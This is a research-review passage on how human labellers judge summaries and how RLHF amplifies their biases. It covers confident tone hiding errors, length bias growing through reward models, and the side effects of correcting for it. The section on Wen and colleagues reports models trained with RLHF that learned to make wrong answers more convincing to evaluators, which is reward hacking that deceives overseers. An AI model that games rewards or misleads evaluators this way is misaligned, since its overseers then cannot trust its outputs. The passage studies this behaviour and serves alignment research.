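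Researchers usually use crowd workers anyway because they cost less. They can also be faster. Dai and colleagues cite a project that collected 7,000 crowd ratings in a day, then needed about ten days to collect 4,200 from three students. But crowd workers don't necessarily represent readers any better than experts do. A worker scoring the hundredth article of the week for money isn't reading to find out the news, and may care about different things from someone who is.

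The objection is weaker for consistency than for relevance. Whether a video camera or a manhole cover caught the guard's fall doesn't depend on who is reading, and the experts agreed strongly on consistency. One of the language models that Haldar and Hockenmaier tested also reached an alpha of 0.726 with the experts on consistency, far above the crowd workers. This is some evidence that the experts were responding to the text and not to a private convention, although the model may have learned from writing by similar experts. What counts as relevant depends on what the reader wants to know, and the experts' alpha on relevance was only 0.398, even though all three had a background in summarisation. Relevance was also the main point in dispute over the copied summaries in 2019.

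## Confident wording and the errors that labellers miss

The SummEval examples suggested that one fault in a summary can lower crowd workers' scores for unrelated qualities. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested for the same effect in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. Their labellers nearly always noticed when a response answered the wrong request, but they missed most factual errors, especially in confidently worded text.

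### One overall score and ten kinds of error

The team gathered 900 outputs for three tasks: summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering "how to" questions. Four language models wrote most of the outputs, and the rest were the datasets' own reference texts. One group of crowd workers scored each output from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked each output for ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, claims to abilities a chatbot lacks, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction.

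A request for a summary includes the article, so an inconsistency is a statement that misreports the article. A factual error is a statement that is false, whatever the article says. A summary that repeats a mistake in the article has a factual error but no inconsistency.

Four people judged each output in each group. The team averaged their scores and took the majority answer on errors, counting a tie as half. To estimate how many points each kind of error takes off the overall score, the team fitted a Lasso regression. In its usual form, this chooses the weights that minimise

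$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(s_j - w_0 + \sum_k w_k e_{jk}\Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_k |w_k|$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs, $s_j$ is the average score of output $j$, and $e_{jk}$ is 1 if labellers found error $k$ in it and 0 if they didn't. The predicted score of an output without errors is $w_0$, and $w_k$ is the number of points that error $k$ costs. The second term pulls the weights towards zero and removes the smallest altogether. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.01.

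Refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistencies also lowered the score, but by much less. Four kinds of error had no weight, but they were the rarest, and the second term shrinks the weights of rare errors most. If an error occurs in a share $p$ of outputs, independently of the others, the term reduces its weight by about $\alpha/(p(1-p))$. For an error found in 1% of outputs, that is about one point on a five-point scale. The regression therefore can't show whether labellers care about grammar or harm.

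The same arithmetic shows that the method didn't create the gap between refusals and factual errors. Refusals have the larger weight even though the second term lowers it by roughly 0.5 points and lowers the weight for factual errors by only about 0.2. The reductions differ because labellers found refusals in about 2% of outputs and factual errors in about 6%.

Noise in the error marks could explain part of the gap, because unreliable marks predict scores less well. Agreement on the marks was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, measured by Gwet's AC1, which tends to be high for rare errors. Refusals are easy to spot, but checking a fact may take a web search. The marks for factual errors were probably much noisier than those for refusals, though they can't have been purely random, since they predicted lower scores from a different group of people.

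Some of the gap is also reasonable, because a refusal gives the user nothing, while a summary with one wrong date may still be useful. The regression covers only the errors that labellers noticed, so it can't show how much the unnoticed ones should have lowered the ratings.

The people who checked for errors also gave an overall score. Their scores correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than the first group's did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that the checklist changed what people looked for. But some increase is likely whenever one person makes both judgements, because their general impression can affect both.

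### Responses to the wrong request

To check that labellers were paying attention, the team sometimes replaced one output in a pair with the same model's response to a different request, such as a summary of another article. Labellers rated the misplaced response lower than the other one more than 97% of the time.

In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed an attention check designed to be simple and visible, despite screening, pilot studies and a bonus for passing. The 24% and the 97% measure different things. A summary of the wrong article is easy to spot from a few words, so the 97% shows that labellers read enough to notice the topic, not that they checked each statement.

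The misplaced responses also tested whether labellers could judge one quality separately from another. These responses came from the same models as the others, so on average they should have been just as accurate and self-consistent. Labellers rightly marked them as irrelevant and inconsistent with the request, and didn't mark them down for repetition, refusal or formatting. But labellers also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than the other responses, despite having been told that a correct but irrelevant response should pass on both counts.

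Hosking and colleagues suspect that labellers form a first impression of a response and expect more errors if that impression is bad. The marks for factual errors have another possible explanation. Labellers can check a summary against the article they were given, but if it summarises a different article, they can only search the web, and a busy labeller may mark as false whatever they can't confirm. That wouldn't explain the marks for self-contradiction, which anyone can check by reading the response alone, so those marks are better evidence that first impressions affect how labellers mark errors.

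Researchers knew of this risk before language models wrote good summaries. *HighRES* (2019), a method for evaluating summaries, put the questions about clarity and fluency on separate screens so that one answer would not affect the other.

Language models used as judges show a similar spillover. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, had three models score the SummEval summaries for consistency. They took summaries with the same human score for consistency and grouped them by whether their scores on the other qualities were similar or very different. A judge that considers only consistency should match the human scores equally well in both groups, but the models' correlation with the human scores differed by 0.12 to 0.22 between them. When the models split each summary into single claims and checked each one, the difference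 fell to 0.05 or 0.06, which could be chance. The same calculation on SummEval's crowd scores could measure spillover in people.

Ratings of separate qualities still carry some distinct information. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 chatbot responses that 1,396 people had rated in 2023. People who cared most about a quality, such as creativity, tended to rate models higher if other participants had found those models strong on it. This held even after the team adjusted for each model's general reputation for quality. People's impressions of accuracy were less discriminating. Longer responses seemed more factual to them, but responses with more numbers and names did not.

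### How a confident tone hides errors

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of the outputs with instructions that labellers couldn't see. They told models to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", to write authoritatively and persuasively, to use simple words as if for a child, or to use technical language. Five models produced 1,500 outputs, some with these instructions and some without. Separate groups of labellers rated overall quality, errors and tone, and the tone ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

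An instruction about tone might also change how many errors a model makes, so the authors carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error and used their own judgements as the standard. The table leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of outputs to 24% under the cautious instruction. The undercount is the authors' rate minus the labellers' rate, in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

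| Tone | Factual errors: labellers | Factual errors: authors | Undercount | Inconsistencies: labellers | Inconsistencies: authors | Undercount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 | 8.5% | 14.6% | 6.0 |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 | 5.0% | 15.2% | 10.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 | 2.6% | 19.3% | 16.7 |

The labellers reported the most errors in the cautious outputs and the fewest in the assertive ones, but the authors found the opposite. In assertive text, labellers reported about one factual error for every eleven that the authors found. The authors noticed that cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

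Complex language had less effect. Labellers reported factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded outputs and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the authors found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. But both assertive and complex wording seemed to hide repetition. The authors found it in 10.5% of assertive outputs and 15.2% of complex ones, while labellers reported it in only 1.2% and 3.2%.

The error rates come from small samples. The percentages for factual errors match counts of 6 in 48 cautious outputs, 12 in 59 with no instruction and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The undercount was 17 points larger for assertive text than for cautious text, with a standard error of about eight, so that difference is probably real. Chance could easily explain the difference between assertive text and text with no instruction, as well as the whole trend for inconsistencies, the kind of error that matters most in a summary.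 There is firmer evidence that labellers reported fewer errors in assertive text, and no sign that it contained fewer.

Majority voting may also make individual labellers seem to miss more errors than they do. Suppose each labeller independently catches 30% of factual errors. If four of them vote and a tie counts as half, only about 22% of the errors are caught in the pooled labels, close to the proportion in the table for outputs with no instruction. A preference label often comes from one person, who may miss fewer errors than these pooled rates suggest.

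The experts were Hosking and colleagues themselves, who knew what they were testing and could recognise an assertive text without seeing the instruction behind it. They might therefore have checked such texts more carefully, and they acknowledge that their judgements are not strictly unbiased. The published error rates also combine all three tasks, so they don't show whether tone hides errors in news summaries as effectively as it does in product descriptions.

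### Whether labellers reward confidence or punish doubt

Overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. These correlations don't show which causes which. Labellers may like an output because it sounds confident, or good outputs may come across as more assertive.

The instructions provide some evidence that tone affects the score. Asking for assertive text raised the quality scores slightly, and asking for cautious text produced the lowest scores. But the instructions also changed the content. When the team asked one model for a sloe gin recipe in a cautious voice, it produced a disclaimer that it didn't know much about sloe gin, followed by a recipe for ordinary gin. A labeller could reasonably mark that answer down for not providing the recipe requested.

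Preference data suggest that labellers penalise expressions of doubt more than they reward expressions of certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four sets of preference labels, including OpenAI's summary comparisons, for both kinds of wording. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, and expressions of certainty in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, labellers chose plain statements 9% more often than emphatic ones, and hedged statements 9% less often than plain ones.

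These gaps are small, and they may not come from tone alone, since a model that hedges may also have a worse answer. The figures also combine summaries with answers to questions. But a hedge in a summary often comes from the source. If someone on Reddit writes that their partner might be lying, a summary that drops "might" presents a suspicion as fact. The 2019 policy made a similar error when it copied the voting-machine example without its "E.g." A labeller who dislikes hedges would prefer the less accurate summary.

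### Bad grammar and false statements

The outputs in Hosking's experiments had too few language errors to show how much fluency matters. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in several versions, deliberately including false statements in some and an English learner's mistakes in others. They then checked and edited the answers by hand. One version with major errors recommended coping with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga.

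Crowd workers made 5,280 comparisons between versions. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of them. The table gives Elo ratings, a scale used in chess, for the versions of about 100 words. When two ratings differ by $d$ points, the higher-rated version should win with probability $1/(1 + 10^{-d/400})$, counting a tie as half a win.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
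|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |

By these ratings, crowd workers would choose a correct answer over one with several major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for experts. Crowd workers were almost evenly split between an answer with major factual errors and a true but ungrammatical one, while experts would choose the true one 78% of the time. The experts' ratings are rough because each version appeared in only a few dozen of their comparisons.

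Time may account for some of the difference between the experts and the crowd workers. The experts spent about two minutes on each comparison, while the crowd workers could submit after 20 seconds. Wu and Aji also found that people generally didn't check facts unless an error was glaring. LongEval's crowd workers detected planted errors in summaries much less accurately than professional writers did, even though labellers of summaries have the source in front of them.

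### Polished openings and newer models

No study appears to have tested whether a polished opening by itself changes how people judge a summary. The closest evidence comes from quiz questions. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about little-known capital cities with only the first words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on nearly 90% of the replies that began with certainty and looked up the answer for about 90% of those that began with doubt. They relied on replies with a plain opening, such as "The answer is", as often as on those with a confident one. But the participants had only these first words to judge by, whereas a labeller can read the rest of a summary and its source.

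Polish throughout a summary has a less obvious effect. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 readers with a background in machine learning three kinds of research abstract: the original, a version edited by Llama 3.1 8B, and one the model wrote from the full paper. One reader attributed a model-written abstract to "a well educated researcher" who could explain the problem eloquently. On average, though, the three kinds didn't differ significantly in clarity. Among readers who didn't know who had written what, the edited abstracts had the lowest average score for trust, though all three averages were close to neutral. The readers judged the abstracts without seeing the papers, so the study can't show whether polish made them miss errors.

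No one seems to have repeated Hosking's two experiments with models from 2025 or 2026. Recent studies have more often tested reward models. All those in *One Bias After Another* (2026) gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated directly than when it followed an expression of uncertainty. This matches the bias against hedging found in human labels, but reward models' biases aren't reliable evidence of labellers' biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied surface features one at a time and found that preference models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons.

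## How training enlarges a bias in the labels

A trained model can show a bias far more strongly than the labels it learned from. In OpenAI's 2020 comparisons, chosen summaries were barely longer than rejected ones, yet the policy ended up writing summaries close to the maximum length. Even if the reward model reproduces labellers' preferences perfectly, training a policy on it can turn a slight preference into consistent behaviour.

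### A worked example with key points and length

Suppose labellers respond to two features of a summary, its length and the number of the post's key points it conveys. The numbers in this example are invented, and the results are calculated from them. When two summaries are the same length, labellers prefer one with an extra key point 73% of the time. When two summaries convey the same key points, labellers prefer one that is ten words longer 55% of the time. The reward model's loss is lowest when an extra key point adds 1 to the reward and ten extra words add 0.2, because $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ and $\sigma(0.2) = 0.55$.

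The starting model's summaries of a post vary a lot in length (standard deviation 20 words) but hardly at all in the number of key points (standard deviation 0.2). The model can easily write more but seldom fits in another point. When labellers compare pairs of these summaries, the longer one wins 61% of the time.

The reward model is the first to strengthen the link with length. It is fitted to thousands of labels, so it averages out their random errors and keeps any consistent pattern. Among the starting model's summaries, reward and length correlate at 0.89, which means length accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in reward, although the longer summary won only 61% of comparisons.

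The policy then looks for the cheapest way to earn reward. The KL penalty makes it expensive to write summaries that the starting model seldom wrote. If a feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ and varies independently of the other, moving its average by $d$ adds $d^2/2s^2$ to the KL divergence. A feature worth $w$ per unit therefore earns

$$wd - \beta\,\frac{d^2}{2s^2}$$

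after the penalty, which is highest at $d = ws^2/\beta$. The table uses a $\beta$ of 0.2.

| | Key points | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation at the start | 0.2 points | 20 words |
| KL divergence needed to earn one unit of reward | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| Average change after training | +0.2 points | +40 words |
| Reward gained | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training adds an average of 40 words to each summary, but only one key point for every five summaries. The trained policy's summary is longer than the starting model's for 92% of posts. The labellers would prefer the trained policy's summaries 72% of the time, but only 55% of the time if they ignored length, so their win rate makes a small improvement look large.

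Real features are less tidy than this, and real training stops short of the optimum. But the same reasoning applies to any cue that is easier to produce than quality, such as the copied sentences seen in 2019 or a confident tone.

### How much of the reward gain was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured these steps on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In the Stack Exchange data, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, having been told to make one helpful and the other unhelpful. For each dataset, they trained a reward model, then used PPO to train a seven-billion-parameter Llama model against it.

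To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length, with each group spanning 20 tokens, and compared the average reward in each group before and after training. A gain within a group can't come from a shift to longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the labels | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
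| Average tokens before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

WebGPT is the only one of the three with labels from people asked to compare answers. They preferred longer answers at a rate not far from chance, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length, and training with that reward model more than doubled the length of the answers. The 2% is a rough figure, because few answers after training were as short as those before it. In a run with three times the KL penalty, the lengths before and after training overlapped more, and the share was 15%. On Stack Exchange, the starting model's answers were already near the length limit, so it had less room to gain reward by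 writing more.

The reward models may also have exaggerated the labels' bias towards length. Their predictions were uncertain for most of the training pairs. Their confident predictions usually favoured the longer answer, and most of the confident mistakes were on pairs where the labels preferred the shorter one. The models may have learned more from a few easy examples in which the label favoured the longer answer than from the many hard ones.

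For the last row of the table, the team replaced the learned reward with one based only on length, $1 - |\ell/L - 1|$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $L$ is a target length. Yet the policies trained on length alone beat the starting model about as often as those trained on the learned reward.

These win rates come from language models prompted to imitate annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may themselves favour length. But a preference for length can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Dropping the KL penalty from length-only training made answers longer on WebGPT and RLCD, but they won less often. The researchers suspect that the penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the policy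 had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

### Whether length stands for content

If training for length made answers more descriptive, some of the extra length was probably useful. Neither the grouping method nor OpenAI's 2020 length correction can detect this, because both attribute everything that comes with length to length itself.

A cleaner test compares texts that differ in a cue but not in substance. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used GPT-4o to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user (sycophancy). Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the answer with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to score it higher (+0.36). Labellers who favour longer answers in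 ordinary data may therefore be choosing the content that tends to come with length, while the reward model learns to credit the length itself.

Even a small imbalance in the labels can grow into a larger bias during training, as it did with jargon. In 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, when only one of the two answers used jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. On the pairs rewritten to vary jargon, the reward models' choices differed from those of most people more than half the time. Lists had a larger advantage in the training data, at 65.5%, but the reward models' choices differed from most people's on only 12.6% of the list pairs. This was because people liked the lists too, so a reward model's strong preference for a feature isn't always an error.

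The people who judged the rewritten pairs hadn't labelled the training data, and they may have noticed a feature more easily when little else had changed. Some of the gap between people and reward models could come from these differences.

The strength of the length cue also varies between datasets. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) found that a rule favouring the longer answer matched crowd workers' choices only 52% of the time in a large set of chatbot conversations from the AI company Anthropic. A similar rule matched almost 70% of the choices in MT-Bench, where graduate students with relevant expertise did most of the labelling. The students compared answers from six models, including GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4, and the longer answers may often have come from better models, so the higher figure doesn't show that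 the students cared more about length.

### Correcting for one cue at a time

Singhal and colleagues tried to break the link between reward and length at several points in training. Penalising length during PPO often stopped the reward from rising at all. They also balanced the labels by discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT this removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 53%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62. Balancing worked well only on Stack Exchange, where the policy trained on balanced labels wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the standard policy 57% of the time.

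The correction tested in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* adds comparisons instead of discarding them. It takes pairs in which neither answer has the unwanted feature, adds the feature to the rejected answer, and trains the reward model to keep rejecting that answer. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For lists and sycophancy, it rose by about four or five points, because the reward models hadn't been overvaluing those features and the new examples pushed them too far against those features.

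A correction that fixes the bias it targets can still create other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token it wrote. They tested three penalty sizes, including zero, with four training runs for each.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
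|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in the model's own words | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but they became more confident and less accurate. The model's confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy roughly unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those questions and length would have called the correction a success. The experiment doesn't settle why accuracy fell, since a shorter answer also leaves less room to work towards the right one.

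Removing one bias can expose another. Suppose that the reward model in the worked example also deducts 0.2 for each hedge, such as "probably", and that the number of hedges has a standard deviation of one and a correlation of 0.5 with length. While the reward favours length, summaries get longer and gain as many hedges as the deduction removes, so measuring hedging would show no change. If developers remove the reward for length, nothing offsets the deduction, and the average summary loses one hedge.

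Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published length corrections on five reward models. One correction cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across a whole set of prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now tended to give shorter answers higher rewards, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. The correlation within prompts matters more, because reward models are used to choose among answers to the same prompt. When the team used the corrected rewards to pick the best of several answers, win rates rose in two cases and fell in two others.

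Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of corrections and found none that reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved to another cue. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, including the two corrections the team had retested. Twelve reported better outputs from the trained policy but didn't track other cues, and 13 didn't measure the quality of the policy's outputs. Many of these corrections may still work. To find out, the team recommends training a policy on the corrected reward, or using that reward to pick the best of several outputs, then checking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

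### Approval without correctness

Measuring whether a model has become better at making wrong answers look right is much harder than counting words. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The models in their study answered questions about long passages and wrote programs, but did not write summaries.

For each question about a passage, a model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it. Evaluators earned more for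 correct verdicts and didn't know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

The team trained two policies for question answering. One used a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The team had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so it trained the programming policy on an automatic check that roughly matched the evaluators' verdicts.

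| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' errors, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positives, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The team counted false positives, which are wrong answers that evaluators judged right, only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on passages in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs by the trained model. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, made more errors after training, so the rise wasn't due to a few gullible people.

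Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had evaluators judge them on 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than under the flawed rewards. Reinforcement learning alone therefore wasn't enough to produce the large rise in false positives. In question answering, evaluators more often said they were unsure, because this reward did nothing to improve the arguments.

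The evaluators judged single outputs rather than choosing between two. The team also didn't vary the evaluators' skill or the time they had, so the study can't show how much the errors would have fallen with more time.

### A replication with the full passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found that the question-answering runs had cut passages to roughly a tenth of their average length before giving them to the policy. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the policy could seldom work out the right answer. The reward models saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage, so they could score little except how plausible the argument sounded.

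Using the published code, they reproduced the pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. They then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell. The full passages therefore account for most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the reasoning step probably stopped the decline.

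This was only a partial replication. Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general reward model, had computing time for only a few runs, and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain those models. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluators can't check long texts in the time they have. The critics reply that the original paper never mentions this, although it presents the training as standard practice.

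Evaluators did approve more of the wrong answers given by the models that Wen and colleagues trained, so the human results still hold for those models. But they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF would produce such models, at least in question answering. They show what can happen when the reward contains almost no information about whether an answer is right. The risk is lower for summaries of Reddit posts, because a labeller can read the whole post in a minute or two and the reward model receives the post along with the summary. It is greater for summaries of books and long reports, which labellers may have no time to read.

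## What disagreement between labellers shows

Labellers who have time to read the whole text still disagree. Stiennon and colleagues print a post by a woman who is about to shop for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. Her own mother left when she was 14, and she worries that trying on dresses will make her cry and that this will cause offence. She is also struggling to organise her bridesmaids. In Summary A, she doubts whether to try on dresses and whether her bridal party can get things done. In Summary B, she expects to become a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. Four labellers chose A and three chose B.

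Stiennon and colleagues consider A inaccurate, because the woman never says she has doubts about trying on dresses. They consider B accurate but think it misses the essence of the post. Even this assessment is debatable, because B slightly overstates her fear when she writes only that she doesn't know whether she will cry. Neither summary mentions her mother, who is the reason for that fear. The pair isn't typical, since the researchers picked it from ten that had divided labellers, to illustrate a conflict between accuracy and coverage.

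The vote alone doesn't reveal why the labellers split. There are at least five possible reasons.

| Source of disagreement | How it could divide these labellers | Would a labeller repeat the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Some skim, and pick A because it is longer or B because it repeats a phrase from the post | Yes if they use a fixed shortcut, often not if they guess |
| Near-equal options | Each summary has a serious fault, so small details decide | Often not |
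| Unclear instructions | Some think that one unsupported statement rules a summary out, and others don't | Usually, until someone clarifies the instructions |
| Different weighting of real qualities | Some care more about accuracy and others about coverage | Usually |
| No settled opinion | Some have no view on which fault is worse and go by whatever strikes them first | Often not |

In their instructions, the researchers ranked essence above accuracy, which favours A. But they also said that there were no firm rules for trading one quality against another, and that labellers would learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

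Chance can also produce a close split. Even if 70% of all labellers would choose A, a group of seven would split four to three, in either direction, about a third of the time.

### Asking the same labeller again

Asking a labeller to judge the same pair of summaries twice can separate some of these explanations. Suppose each labeller has a fixed probability of choosing summary A over summary B, with mean $m$ and variance $v$ across labellers. Two different labellers then agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. One labeller who judges the pair twice, without remembering the first answer, makes the same choice with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2 + 2v$. The difference, $2v$, measures the stable differences between labellers.

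If four-sevenths of labellers always chose summary A and the rest always chose summary B, two labellers picked at random would agree about 51% of the time, but each would repeat their own choice every time. If every labeller were undecided and chose A with a probability of four-sevenths each time, two labellers would still agree about 51% of the time, but each would repeat their own choice only about 51% of the time.

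Few projects test whether labellers repeat their own labels. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language research, in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported doing so. Most of the people interviewed for the 2026 study relied on agreement between labellers instead.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people repeat their own judgements. Participants compared two chatbot answers to a question they had asked in the past, one written with access to personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 pairs again and preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). They repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones, but the sample is so small that this difference could be due to chance. Some of the other 32% may not have been reversals, because changing to "about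 the same" also counted as not repeating a choice.

The question in that study was partly a matter of personal taste, so the 68% may not apply to summaries. Under the model above, labellers repeat their own choices at least as often, on average, as they agree with one another. OpenAI's 2020 labellers agreed on 72% of training pairs, so they should have repeated their own choices on those pairs at least 72% of the time.

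Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than quality. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labellers rated how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again later in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and their two ratings never differed by more than one point.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring labellers by repeating questions. In its calculations, this works better than checking labels against an expert's across a wide range of sample sizes, especially when opinion on the pairs is evenly divided and even a careful labeller will often disagree with the expert. But a labeller who always picks the longer summary would also pass a repeat test, because their answers would be perfectly consistent.

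*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that rereading was more common among labellers who agreed, while going back and forth at least twice between two responses was more common among those who disagreed. Rereading may be a sign of care and going back and forth a sign of indecision, though a difficult pair could cause both indecision and disagreement.

Asking labellers for their reasons is less reliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. People noticed only 9% of these swaps. One person, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", though it wrongly calls Lucifer a planet.

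This makes a plausible explanation weak evidence of how someone made a choice. People may still have had a preference when they chose, and later forgotten which answer was which because they could no longer see the two side by side. OpenAI relied partly on labellers' explanations when it investigated their preference for lead-3, although it could also check those explanations against the articles.

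### Removing inconsistent labellers

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for labellers who contradicted themselves in two datasets that use 100-point scales, PRISM (ratings of chatbot responses) and PluriHarms (ratings of harm). When one person rated two very similar items, the team counted the ratings as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. This happened in 20% of such pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. The team then examined what an obvious remedy, dropping the inconsistent labellers, would do in PluriHarms.

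In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistencies involved the same prompt and response. The team classified 25 of them as "non-attitudes", or ratings given without an opinion. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another 14 seemed to come from opinions formed on the spot. For example, someone gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Four looked like errors in doing the task, and one seemed to come from a real opinion that hadn't settled.

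These classifications are the researchers' interpretations, and inattention could also explain the ratings of the greeting. The team replies that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that it varied with wording and content. The 44 cases can't show how often people repeat a rating, because the team selected them for being inconsistent.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording, and 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version.

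The less consistent half of the labellers rated requests as 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did, so their inconsistency was not only random error, which would tend to cancel out in the average. The difference between the two halves helps explain why removing the least consistent labellers reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

These were ratings of harm, not of summaries, and the flips don't show which verdicts were right. Removing people at random would also flip some close verdicts. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and severity, because someone who rates every dangerous request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, filtering could select severe labellers instead of careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

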